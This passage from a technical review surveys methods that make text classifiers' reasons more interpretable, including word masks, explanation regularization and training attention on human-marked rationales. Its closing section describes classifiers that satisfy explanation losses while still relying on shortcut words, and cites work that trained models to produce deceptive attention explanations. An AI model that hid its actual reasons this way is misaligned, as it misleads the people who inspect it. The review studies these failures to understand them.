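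*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) has a similar structure. A language model receives a whole contract and a claim about it, and returns a verdict with word-for-word quotations. A lawyer can check that the quotations exist and support the verdict. But the model had access to the whole contract throughout, so text it didn't quote may have influenced the verdict. To rule that out, a second model would have to reach the verdict from the quotations alone.

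Letting the model rewrite its evidence weakens the guarantee in another way. In *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a language model first reasons about how retrieved passages bear on a question, then combines the useful information into a short narrative. A system that answers from the narrative alone ignores everything outside it. But the narrative is new text rather than a subset of the passages, so the first model can write its conclusion directly into it, whereas a selector limited to the original words would have to encode the answer in what it selects, such as a full stop.

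*EviGen* (2026) stays closer to the original design. Its selection stage ranks items from a patient's record by how well they predict an outcome, such as death, and a language model then writes an explanation from the selected items only. The evaluation checks whether the explanation's statements match the record and whether its reasoning is consistent. For predictions of mortality, explanations by Llama 3.1 8B passed both checks 6.1% of the time with the full record, 13.7% with passages found by a text search, and 58.8% with the selected items. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama reached 56.3% with the same items. The selected items probably help because the language model no longer has to work out which evidence matters and only has to report it. The selection stage now does that, and neither check tests whether it ranked the items for good medical reasons.

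## Can training clarify a model's reasons without human guidance?

A select-then-predict model hides the dropped words from its predictor, but the selector's choice of words can encode the answer, and accuracy often falls. Other methods keep an ordinary classifier that receives the whole text and change only how it learns, without using human markings of good evidence. They aim to make the classifier depend on fewer words, or depend on them in a simpler way, so that its predictions are easier to explain.

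### A random switch for every word

Chen and Ji trained the more readable models in their examples with a method called the variational word mask, or VMASK. It adds a layer after the embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers called its embedding. The new layer gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of being kept. Each time a word occurs during training, the program draws a 1 with this probability and a 0 otherwise, then multiplies the word's embedding by the result, so a 0 blanks the word out for that step.

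A one-layer network computes the keep probability only from the word's own embedding. "Gimmicky" therefore has the same probability in every review, and Chen and Ji treat this number as the word's overall importance for the task. Because the probability doesn't depend on the surrounding text, VMASK cannot favour a word in one review and reject it in another, as the selectors of Lei and colleagues can, but its mask also cannot carry a private code.

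The program makes random draws only during training. At test time, it multiplies each word's embedding by the word's keep probability, so a probability of 0.5 halves the embedding.

### From mutual information to a loss

Chen and Ji derive their loss from the information bottleneck, an older idea about compressing data while keeping what is useful for a task. Let X be the text, Y the label and Z the text after masking. The goal is to maximise

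I(Z; Y) − β × I(Z; X)

where I is mutual information, as before, and β sets the balance. The masked text should reveal a lot about the label and little else about the original text. Computing either term exactly would require the true probabilities of all texts and labels, so Chen and Ji replace both with quantities that a program can calculate:

1. In the first term, they replace the true probability of the label given the masked text with the classifier's own estimate, p(y | z). This can only lower the average log-probability, so I(Z; Y) is at least the average of log p(y | z) plus a constant. Maximising this average is the same as minimising the ordinary task loss over random masks.
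2. The second term is at most KL[q(z | x) ‖ p₀(z)], averaged over texts. Here q is the distribution of masked texts that the layer produces, and p₀ is a fixed distribution chosen in advance. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.
3. Only the mask R is random, so they write this term as KL[q(R | x) ‖ p₀(R)]. For p₀ they choose a fair coin flip for every word.
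4. For a word with keep probability p, the divergence from a fair coin is ln 2 − H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the draw. It is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 or 1.

Without the constants, this leaves

total loss = average task loss − β × sum of H(p) over the words

In practice, the program draws one mask per text at each step and uses Gumbel-softmax to obtain gradients. It phases in the entropy term because otherwise all the probabilities may settle at 0.5.

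The third step weakens the link to the original goal. When every keep probability is 0.5, the divergence is zero even though half of the words remain, so zero divergence doesn't mean that the masked text reveals nothing about the original. The entropy term measures how far the masks are from coin flips and does not limit the information in Z. The loss was derived from the information bottleneck, but that doesn't guarantee that training discards irrelevant words.

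### A useful word and a useless word

Suppose the task loss for "It becomes gimmicky instead of compelling" is 0.10 when the classifier receives "gimmicky" and 0.70 when it doesn't. Suppose also that the loss is 0.30 with or without "it". With β = 0.2, and considering each word separately, the total loss for different keep probabilities is:

| Keep probability | "gimmicky" | "it" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
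| 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Training moves "gimmicky" to about 0.95 and "it" to 0.50. In this simplified setting, the best keep probability has an exact formula:

p = σ(benefit / β)

where σ is the sigmoid function and the benefit is the amount by which keeping the word lowers the task loss. For "gimmicky" the benefit is 0.6, which gives σ(3) = 0.95. A word with no benefit gets σ(0) = 0.5. Only a word that raises the loss falls below 0.5. If keeping a word raised the loss by 0.3, its probability would be 0.18.

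Without the entropy term, the probabilities don't spread out. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, set β to zero in a related model, and all the mask values ended up close to 1.

### What the masks changed

Chen and Ji tested three kinds of classifier: a convolutional network (CNN), which scans short runs of words; an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network; and BERT. The seven datasets covered film and restaurant reviews, news topics, types of question, and whether a sentence is subjective. The masked model was more accurate than the ordinary one in all 21 combinations, by between 0.01 and 2.6 percentage points. These are the results for long film reviews (IMDB) and types of question (TREC):

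| Model | IMDB: ordinary | VMASK | L2X | TREC: ordinary | VMASK | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 89.06% | 90.10% | 78.94% | 92.40% | 93.02% | 61.00% |
| LSTM | 88.39% | 90.07% | 67.45% | 90.40% | 90.80% | 46.00% |
| BERT | 91.80% | 93.04% | 71.75% | 96.40% | 97.00% | 93.20% |

L2X ("learning to explain") scores words by how informative they are about a finished model's prediction. Chen and Ji built a version of it into training, where it multiplied each embedding by a learned score, and accuracy fell by up to 44 points. A drop this large is puzzling because they trained this version on the task loss alone, so the scores could in principle have become equal and left the classifier almost unchanged. The drop is probably due more to the difficulty of training this version than to weighting words in general.

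VMASK's accuracy gains are small enough to need caution. TREC has 500 test questions, so BERT's improvement there amounts to three questions. *Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer* (Sekhon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ordinary BERT trained on the same task scored 97.40%, more than the masked model. On film reviews with five grades, it lists the masked BERT slightly below the ordinary one, at 51.36% against 51.63%, whereas the 2020 paper has the masked BERT 1.1 points ahead. The gain on IMDB is better supported because it was measured on 25,000 reviews. Overall, the masks don't seem to reduce accuracy, but it's less clear that they improve it.

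In Chen and Ji's deletion tests with LIME and SampleShapley, the masked model had the larger drop in confidence in 39 of 42 comparisons, with one tie. The largest gain was 11 points, for BERT on SST-2 under LIME. BERT's figure rose only from 10.63 to 12.64 on IMDB and from 36.00 to 36.16 on the five-grade reviews.

### Did the explanations improve?

A larger drop may not mean a better explanation. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two formulas, each a weighted sum of four yes-or-no features. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first formula, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. The correct attributions are the weights themselves. Deleting the features from largest weight to smallest and averaging the drops gives 0.75 for the first formula and 0.90 for the second. Both explanations are perfect, but the formula that depends on fewer features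 scores higher.

Edin and colleagues list Chen and Ji's paper among eleven studies whose comparisons between models may therefore be misleading. To correct for this, they rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any deletion order could give for that model and text. The rescaling greatly changed how models ranked on news topics, where the rank correlation between old and new comprehensiveness scores was only 0.25. On SST-2 the correlation was 0.89, so the older scores may be a fair guide there. Edin and colleagues did not retest VMASK.

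Deletion tests also suit VMASK better than the ordinary classifier, because only VMASK trains on texts with hidden words. Madsen and colleagues consider such training necessary for valid attributions of this kind. VMASK's higher scores could therefore come from relying more heavily on fewer words, from a better fit with the test, or from both.

In a more direct check, Chen and Ji gave each classifier only the few words of a text with the highest learned keep probabilities and compared its label with the one it gave for the full text. With two words, the CNN and LSTM gave the same label about 80% of the time, even on IMDB, where reviews average 268 words. Agreement was lower for BERT, perhaps because it uses more context. At least for the smaller networks, then, the probabilities identify words that are often enough to determine the prediction.

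### What the masks leave in

In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the ten words with the highest keep probabilities all scored above 0.8, including rare words such as "funnest" and "craveable". The ten most frequent words all scored around 0.5. Chen and Ji take this as a sign that the model is less likely to rely on irrelevant words. But the formula above gives 0.5 to any word that provides no benefit, so the mask weakens these words without removing them. Later layers can amplify them, so VMASK doesn't offer the guarantee that a select-then-predict model does.

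A fixed importance for each word also ignores context. "Compelling" is praise in most reviews and should get a high keep probability, but in "gimmicky instead of compelling" it supports the opposite label. Sekhon and colleagues give the example of "different", which is a weak sign of sentiment alone but a strong one in "refreshingly different". Their layer learns which pairs of words interact and mixes their embeddings before the classifier processes them. With an LSTM, it reached 46.47% accuracy on five-grade reviews, against 44.12% for VMASK. With BERT, it reached 92.48% on IMDB, below VMASK's 93.04%. *Interpretable Research Replication Prediction via Variational Contextual Consistency Sentence Masking* (2022) makes the masks themselves depend on context and applies them to whole sentences.

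The most basic limit is that the formula measures benefit only as a reduction in task loss. If "becomes" helps classifier A predict negative labels, it gets a high keep probability, just as "gimmicky" does.

### Giving synonyms the same importance

One sign of a poor reason is that replacing a word with a synonym changes the prediction. Attack programs exploit this weakness by swapping words until the classifier gives a different label. Ordinary adversarial training adds these altered texts, correctly labeled, to the training data. Chen and Ji (2022) point out that after this training, a classifier can label the original and altered texts correctly but for different reasons. In one of their examples, it relies on "clever" in the original review and on the neutral word "cinema" in the altered one.

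Their method, FLAT (feature-level adversarial training), uses the VMASK layer and adds a penalty for unequal importance:

total loss = VMASK loss on original and altered texts + λ × sum of |φ(word) − φ(substitute)|

where φ is a word's keep probability. If "fantastic" has a probability of 0.95 and its substitute "marvelous" has 0.50, the pair adds 0.45λ to the loss. The program attacks the classifier, trains it on the results, and repeats this three to five times so that later attacks target the improved model.

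This table gives the accuracy on SST-2 after an attack with TextFooler, a widely used program of this kind:

| Model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.1% | 12.4% | 17.8% |
| CNN | 2.0% | 2.5% | 37.1% |
| BERT | 4.7% | 5.6% | 12.4% |
| DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT) | 5.2% | 8.0% | 11.6% |

Accuracy on unaltered texts changed little. The explanations also became more consistent. For BERT, the five most important words in the original and altered versions overlapped by 64% with FLAT and 56% with either of the other methods, counting synonyms as the same word. Removing either part of the loss lowered the LSTM's accuracy after an attack, from 17.8% to 10.0% without the synonym penalty and to 8.2% without the entropy term. Models trained against TextFooler also resisted six other attack programs better, though sometimes only slightly.

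The attacks still defeated BERT on most reviews. Some of the substitutes are also doubtful. In one example, the program replaced "a treat" with "a cure", so FLAT pushes the classifier to give "cure" the same importance as "treat" in every review. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a good reason. A classifier that relies equally on "becomes" and "grows" incurs no synonym penalty, although neither word is a good reason to call a film bad.

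### Making predictions follow a simple formula

If a classifier behaves too irregularly near an example for any weighted sum to fit, LIME's explanation will be wrong however carefully LIME computes it. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, train the model so that such a formula fits. Their method, ExpO (explanation-based optimization), adds a penalty that the program computes for each training example x:

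1. Sample several points close to x.
2. Compute the model's prediction for each point.
3. Find the weighted sum that best fits these predictions.
4. Take the average squared error of the fit as the interpretability loss, and add λ times this loss to the task loss.

Suppose a model predicts 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 as one feature rises in equal steps. The best-fitting straight line is flat, at 0.63, and the penalty is 0.14. Predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 lie exactly on a line, so their penalty is zero. The model can still be complicated overall, because different examples can have different lines.

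Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on tables of named features, such as house prices and hospital records, rather than on text. The error of the fitted explanations fell by at least 25% and often by more than half, while predictions were about as accurate or slightly more so. In a user study, 54 participants had to raise a model's predicted house price by a set amount, changing one feature at a time and using the explanation to choose which. They needed 8.00 changes on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Twenty-eight found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary model's and 15 had no preference. The user study is stronger evidence than a deletion score, because people used the explanations to predict what the model would do.

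Applying the method to text would be harder, because a program can raise a house's age slightly but can only keep, remove or replace a word. The full method also needs at least as many sampled points as features, so a 200-word review with one keep-or-drop feature per word would require at least 200 extra predictions each time it came up in training. A version that needs less computation varies one randomly chosen feature at a time, but it improved the explanations less on average. As with FLAT, the penalty does not depend on which features the model uses, so a shortcut with a perfectly linear effect incurs no penalty.

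### Training attention to meet the criteria

*IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024) turns four criteria for good explanations directly into losses, and training adjusts the explanation to meet one or more of them. The explanation is a score for each word, computed from the model's attention. Attention takes place in many layers, each with several parallel parts called heads, so IvRA learns how much weight to give each layer, each head and each number inside the heads.

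Two of them are the deletion measures from the ERASER benchmark. With L for the loss on the model's own predicted label, their penalties are

comprehensiveness loss = max(0, 1 + L(full text) − L(text without the rationale))

sufficiency loss = max(0, 0.1 + L(rationale alone) − L(full text))

Removing the rationale should raise the loss by at least 1, and the rationale alone should give a loss at least 0.1 lower than the full text. With the invented probabilities used earlier for classifiers A and B, the penalties are:

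| Classifier and rationale | Comprehensiveness loss | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|
| B, "gimmicky" | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| A, "gimmicky" | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| A, "becomes" | 0.25 | 0.18 |

These losses push A to display "becomes", the honest explanation, instead of "gimmicky". They put little pressure on A to change what it relies on.

Simulatability is how well someone can learn to predict the model's outputs. Xie and colleagues measure it with a second network, the student, trained on the model's predictions and explanations. Training updates the student, then adjusts the main model's explanations to help the student match that model's predictions more accurately. At test time, the student predicts without the explanations. The fourth criterion, consistency, requires similar texts to have similar explanations. Its loss divides the divergence between two explanations by the distance between the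 model's internal states for the two texts, so it penalizes the same divergence more when those states are closer.

With a BERT-sized model called ELECTRA, IvRA did better than LIME on all four criteria. On IMDB, comprehensiveness rose from 0.139 to 0.323, and sufficiency, where lower is better, fell from 0.131 to 0.040. These are partly the scores that training optimised, so they are weak evidence of better explanations. The criteria also conflicted. Models trained for several at once did worse on each than models trained for that one alone. Consistency was the hardest to combine with the others, and it also had the largest cost in accuracy:

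| Criterion | Film reviews (IMDB) | Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | Questions about a passage (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 95.4% | 91.2% | 89.9% |
| Simulatability | 95.0% | 89.8% | 89.0% |
| Comprehensiveness | 93.1% | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| Sufficiency | 95.2% | 90.3% | 89.4% |
| Consistency | 87.6% | 84.7% | 79.5% |

Comparing explanations with words that people have marked is a more independent check, since IvRA never trains on those markings. Xie and colleagues did this with film reviews, measuring how well each explanation separated the marked words from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training for simulatability scored 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the model's average attention and 0.58 for LIME. Training for comprehensiveness scored only 0.62 and training for consistency 0.53, both worse than average attention. So training without human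 guidance can move explanations either closer to human reasons or further from them.

### Exact contributions and stronger shortcuts

A more recent method changes the arithmetic inside the classifier so that it needs no separate explanation tool. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, start from a pretrained model such as BERT, modify its layers and then train it on the task as usual. An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by weights w and adds a constant, the bias. The modified layer has no bias and computes

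(w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

where w has length 1 and cos(x, w) measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. With B = 1.5, a close match of 0.9 keeps 95% of its strength, and a weak match of 0.1 keeps only 32%. To produce a strong signal, training therefore has to align the weights closely with patterns that matter for the task.

Without bias terms, the score for a label is exactly the sum of one contribution from each token, and the program can read these contributions off directly. But the weights that determine them depend on the whole text, so deleting a word can change the other words' contributions, and the score may not fall by the amount that word contributed.

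In deletion tests, these contributions did better than every post-hoc method. The comparison uses a single model, so Edin and colleagues' objection doesn't apply. For the modified BERT on IMDB, comprehensiveness was 75.3 points with the built-in contributions and 70.1 with LIME. Five annotators also rated 50 explanations from the modified BERT as clearer and more reasonable than post-hoc explanations of an ordinary BERT. Accuracy fell by about one point or less on news topics and hate speech, but from 94.06% to 89.85% on IMDB. Twenty rounds of additional training on unlabelled text raised it to 91.75%.

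Wang and colleagues also checked how their method affected shortcuts, such as labelling a post toxic because it contains the word "black". In their hate-speech data, 49.0% of the test posts containing that word had the toxic label. An ordinary BERT gave that label to 52.9% of these posts, and the modified BERT gave it to 56.9% with B = 1.5 and 73.5% with B = 2.5. A higher B concentrates the prediction on fewer tokens, and here it strengthened the model's reliance on the shortcut. The clearer explanations make such a shortcut easier to notice, but a person still has to recognise that it is a bad reason and find a way to train it out.

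## Can people teach a model which reasons to use?

The most direct way to remove a shortcut is to have a person point it out and then penalise the model during training for relying on it. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, calls this explanation regularization. The thesis retells a story about a father who teaches his son what a sports car is by calling out whenever one drives past. After ten minutes the boy points to an old red Beetle and calls it a sports car, because all the sports cars so far were red. Enough examples would eventually correct him, but telling him that colour doesn't matter is quicker.

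### Penalising the wrong reasons

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) turns that kind of remark into a loss. A person marks the features of a training example that should not affect the answer, and training penalises the model if its prediction is sensitive to them:

total loss = task loss + λ₁ × Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

For each feature of each example, A is 1 if the person marked the feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The slope g is how fast the sum of the log-probabilities of all the labels changes as the feature changes. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large parameters θ. The loss doesn't reward large slopes on relevant features, because a confident model can rightly have small slopes there and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

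Take a linear classifier with two features, "gimmicky" and "becomes", each worth 1 if the review contains the word and −1 if it doesn't. The score is s = w₁ × gimmicky + w₂ × becomes, and the probability of "negative" is p = σ(s). Suppose every negative training review contains both words and every positive one contains neither. A small increase in s raises log p at the rate 1 − p and lowers log(1 − p) at the rate p, so the slope for "becomes" is g = (1 − 2p) × w₂. If a person marks "becomes" as irrelevant, λ₁ = 0.1 and we ignore the last term, three sets of weights compare as follows:

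| w₁ ("gimmicky") | w₂ ("becomes") | Task loss | Penalty | Total | p for a review with only "becomes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.737 | 0.786 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.049 | 0.184 | 0.233 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

All three classifiers fit the training data equally well. Ordinary training that starts both weights at zero would raise them at the same rate, because the two words always occur together, so it would pass through the middle row. The penalty is lowest for the bottom row, and only that classifier classifies "The second half becomes magnificent" as positive with high confidence.

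Ross and colleagues tested the loss on images of handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. Each image had a small grey square in one corner, whose shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network labelled 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as a network trained on clean digits.

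Developers can't choose λ₁ by the usual method of measuring accuracy on held-out data, because those data normally contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the task loss are about the same size, and found that a tenfold error made little difference. People don't need to mark every example. In a toy set of coloured images that two rules could classify, the network always learned the same rule without marks. Marking about 1,000 images, 5% of the set, made it learn the other rule, and marking 50 was enough if every training step included marked images.

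When nobody knows what the shortcut is, Ross and colleagues train a model, mark whatever it was most sensitive to as irrelevant, train another model, and repeat. An expert can then compare the models and pick the one with the best reasons. On the digits, one round restored normal accuracy. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the models used different words from round to round, but their test accuracy was unstable.

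### Identity words in a toxicity filter

In those tests, the researchers had mostly built the shortcut themselves. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) dealt with one that arose naturally. Liu and Avci trained a convolutional network to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The network gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%.

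They penalised attributions instead of slopes, because a slope can miss a word's influence. Suppose a model's output rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as a word's embedding goes from blank to half strength, and then stays flat. The slope at full strength is zero, so the penalty of Ross and colleagues would also be zero, although deleting the word changes the prediction completely. Integrated gradients, the attribution method that Liu and Avci chose, averages the slope along the whole path from a blank input to the real text:

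attribution = (real value − blank value) × average slope along the path

In the example this gives 0.8. The attributions of all the words add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and for the blank. The training loss is then

total loss = task loss + λ × Σ (attribution − target)²

with a target of 0 for every word on a list of identity terms and no penalty for other words. After this training, "I am gay" scored 14.1% and "I am straight" 14.4%.

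To measure bias more widely, Liu and Avci put different identity terms into the same template sentences, such as "Being ___ is wonderful". For each term they took the gap between its error rate and the overall error rate, and added up the gaps. They also compared their method with a blunter one that replaces every identity term with the same placeholder:

| Training | Accuracy on real comments | F1 on real comments | Gaps in false alarms | Gaps in missed toxicity |
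|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 0.728 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Placeholder for identity terms | 93.9% | 0.607 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 95.8% | 0.752 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The penalty removed nearly all the bias without the loss of accuracy that the placeholder caused. Its main drawback was the extra computation, which lengthened training from one minute to 30, or to six with a coarser average over the path. Developers can also apply the penalty to a model that is already trained, and two more passes through the data removed most of the bias.

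Liu and Avci acknowledge that the classifier now ignores identity terms even when a writer uses one as an insult. Someone also has to list the terms, and the method doesn't remove shortcuts that involve unlisted words.

People can also set targets for what the model should use. Liu and Avci set the target to 1 for a list of swear words and other toxic terms. This raised accuracy considerably when the network had only 1% or 5% of the training data, but it helped less with more data, because the network then learned to use those words anyway. Even with these targets, the network did no better with very little data than a simple rule that flags any comment containing a listed word.

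### Fitting attention to human marks

Annotators can mark the words that justify each training text's label, instead of giving one list for the whole task. An extra loss then penalizes the model's attributions for differing from these marks. Attention is often used as the attribution because the network already computes it.

Suppose an annotator marks only "gimmicky" in "It becomes gimmicky instead of compelling". The target is 1 for that word and 0 for the other five. If the model's attention is 0.5 on "becomes", 0.3 on "gimmicky" and 0.2 on the other four words combined, the interpretability loss is the mean absolute error, (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 6 ≈ 0.23. Annotators mark only the training texts, and the finished classifier doesn't need marks.

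Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, asked whether this makes a classifier better at its task. They trained BigBird, a relative of BERT that can process long texts, on sentences from film reviews, then tested it on other kinds of review. They combined three sorts of attribution with six ways of measuring the mismatch. None of the 18 combinations was significantly more accurate on new sentences from the original source, but many did better out of distribution:

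| Training | Film-review sentences (same source) | Product reviews | Restaurant reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Attention fitted to marks | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Gradient attributions fitted to marks | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Gradient attributions fitted to a word list | 94.5% | 92.0% | 94.1% | 95.8% |
| Separately trained attributions fitted to marks (worst variant) | 94.1% | 86.4% | 83.6% | 74.7% |

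The same pattern appeared in a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One of the gradient variants raised macro F1 from 46.2 to 54.2 on a dataset the model had not trained on. The benefit shows up mainly on new sources, probably because shortcuts are more likely to fail there.

The size of these gains is uncertain because each figure is an average of three runs, and the ordinary model's accuracy on long film reviews varied a lot between runs. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained the same kind of network on the same sentences fifteen times. Fitting attention to the marks raised macro F1 on long film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, a gain of 2.1 points, whereas Joshi and colleagues found a 6.3-point gain in accuracy. Much of the improvement came because fewer runs generalised badly.

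The benefit also depends on the model. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained the last-layer attention of BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, which have between 110 and 160 million parameters, to match human marks. They split six datasets into 14 tasks and trained each model three times per task. Average F1 rose in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, about as many as one would expect if the marks had no effect. Only ten of these gains were consistent across the runs, five of them for BERT and none for GPT-Neo.

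BERT's largest gain was in recognising arguments on topics absent from its training data, where F1 rose from 0.69 to about 0.79. The other three models got worse at this task. Kamp and colleagues always gave the two losses equal weight, so a better weighting might remove some of the failures. It is still hard to predict from their results whether marks will help a particular classifier.

### Which marks help

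Some marks are more useful than others. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) studied MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages. An ordinary BERT answered 68% of the questions correctly when given the full passage and 74% when given only the question and the sentences people had marked. This advantage disappeared once the researchers removed about 40% of the marked words, but adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm.

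When given only the marked sentences, BERT answered about a quarter of the questions wrong. It would have answered 27% of these correctly from the full passage. People may leave out context that seems obvious to them. In another dataset, an annotator checking whether the film company Legendary Entertainment belongs to Warner Bros. marked the companies' agreement to make films together but not the sentence naming Legendary's actual owner.

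Carton and colleagues used these findings to improve a select-then-predict model whose selector learns from human marks. They penalised it more for missing a marked word than for adding an extra one, made it select whole sentences, and let the predictor read the full text with the selected words tagged. They also tried ignoring marks that led BERT astray, which didn't help. The table shows accuracy on three tasks:

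| Task | BERT with full text | Selector trained on marks | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (MultiRC) | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| Checking claims against Wikipedia (FEVER) | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The last gain is not statistically significant, and each best variant came from a search over 36 or 72 models, so the improvements may be slightly overstated. All three variants also let the predictor read untagged words, so they lose the select-then-predict guarantee.

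Human marks can even reveal the answer through their pattern. In e-SNLI, annotators received different marking instructions for different labels, so the pattern partly indicates the label. This is probably why, when Carton and colleagues trained BERT on the marked words, it reached nearly 100% accuracy from those words alone.

Annotators also disagree about which words matter. Kamp and colleagues combined several people's marks on hateful posts, keeping either every word that anyone marked or only the words that everyone marked. Compared with ordinary training, ModernBERT's F1 rose by 22% when they kept every marked word and by 14% when they kept only the words everyone marked. They conclude that it is better to include disputed words.

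That conclusion fits Carton and colleagues' finding about missing words, but the numbers don't support it well. The ordinary models never use the marks, so they should score the same in both comparisons. Yet ModernBERT's starting scores were 0.50 and 0.55, and its final scores work out to about 0.61 with the broader marks and 0.62 with the stricter ones. The larger percentage gain came from the lower starting score. The 0.05 difference between starting scores that should have been the same is also larger than most of the gains in the study.

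Marking words in every training text takes a lot of work, but Joshi and colleagues found that general lists of positive and negative words often worked as well. The lists did less well on artificial sentences that test particular skills, where only one of the variants beat ordinary training. They also report that an hour spent marking words improved results on new sources more than an hour spent labelling extra texts. A program derived their film-review marks from sentiment ratings that people had given to individual phrases, so annotators didn't highlight reasons there either. A large language model could also supply marks, but training on them would teach the classifier to use the kinds of reasons the language model marks, and a person would still have to check those.

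### When an explanation adds anything

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) suggests a more general reason for the mixed results. An explanation can help only if it contains something the model doesn't already know and can't easily work out from the examples.

They tested this with an artificial task. Each example is a list of 20 numbers, and its label depends on whether one particular number occurs more often than another. A code at the start of the list determines which two numbers to compare, and an explanation states the rule for that code. With 500 codes and only ten training examples for each, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, labelled about 62% of new lists correctly. When it could also look up explanations of earlier examples, it reached over 98%. With ten times as many examples but no explanations, it reached only 87%. But when there were few codes and many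 examples of each, the model learned the rules without explanations.

In a further experiment, every list contained two pairs of numbers, one that decided the label and one that was a distraction. Hase and Bansal gave the model explanations that named only the deciding pair, which is much like telling it which reason to use. Accuracy stayed around 75%, about what a model would get by using both pairs. The explanation was two more numbers at the end of the list, and nothing marked them as an instruction. Looking up explanations also did not help on three real datasets.

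These explanations were extra input, whereas the penalties of Ross and colleagues act directly on how the model computes its answer, so the failure to use the named pair doesn't show that penalties would fail. The point about missing information also applies to penalties, and it fits Liu and Avci's experiment with toxic words, where the benefit shrank as the training data grew.

### Satisfying the loss without changing the reasons

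A model can lower an explanation loss by changing its attributions without changing how it makes predictions. This is easy when the attributions are attention weights. Suppose a lower layer copies information about "becomes" into the position of "gimmicky". The last layer can then put all its attention on "gimmicky", which brings the attention loss to zero, while the prediction still depends on the shortcut word "becomes".

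Ferreira and colleagues found evidence of this in trained models. They fitted one attribution to the marked words, then checked the others. Their plausibility score measures how well an attribution ranks the marked words above the rest, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Rollout combines the attention of all layers, and DecompX traces each word's contribution through the whole network.

| Training | Last-layer attention | Rollout | DecompX | F1, same source | F1, long film reviews |
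|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Last-layer attention fitted to marks | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Rollout fitted to marks | 37.0 | 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| Rollout forced to fit closely | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

Fitting last-layer attention more than doubled its plausibility but left the other two attributions almost unchanged. The last row comes from a stricter training method that minimises the task loss while holding the explanation loss close to its lowest possible value. All the attributions moved towards the marked words only under this stricter method, and the model became less accurate.

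Researchers had already argued for years about whether attention explains a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention often disagreed with other measures of importance, and that very different attention weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that replacing the attention weights of a finished model shows little, because the rest of the network had learned to work with the original ones. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects from an explanation. A plausible account may still be useful even if other accounts are possible.

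In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues deliberately trained models to produce misleading explanations. The models put very little attention on forbidden words, such as words that reveal gender, but still used them. The results of Ferreira and colleagues suggest that something similar can happen even when developers sincerely want the model to use better reasons.

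This objection is weaker against methods tested by changing the input. Liu and Avci's classifier gave almost the same prediction for "I am gay" and "I am straight", and the digit classifier of Ross and colleagues stayed accurate when the grey squares became random. Rearranging an attribution could not have produced either result. Both methods were also easier than training on human marks, because the model only had to stop using a few known features, rather than base its whole decision on a small set of words.

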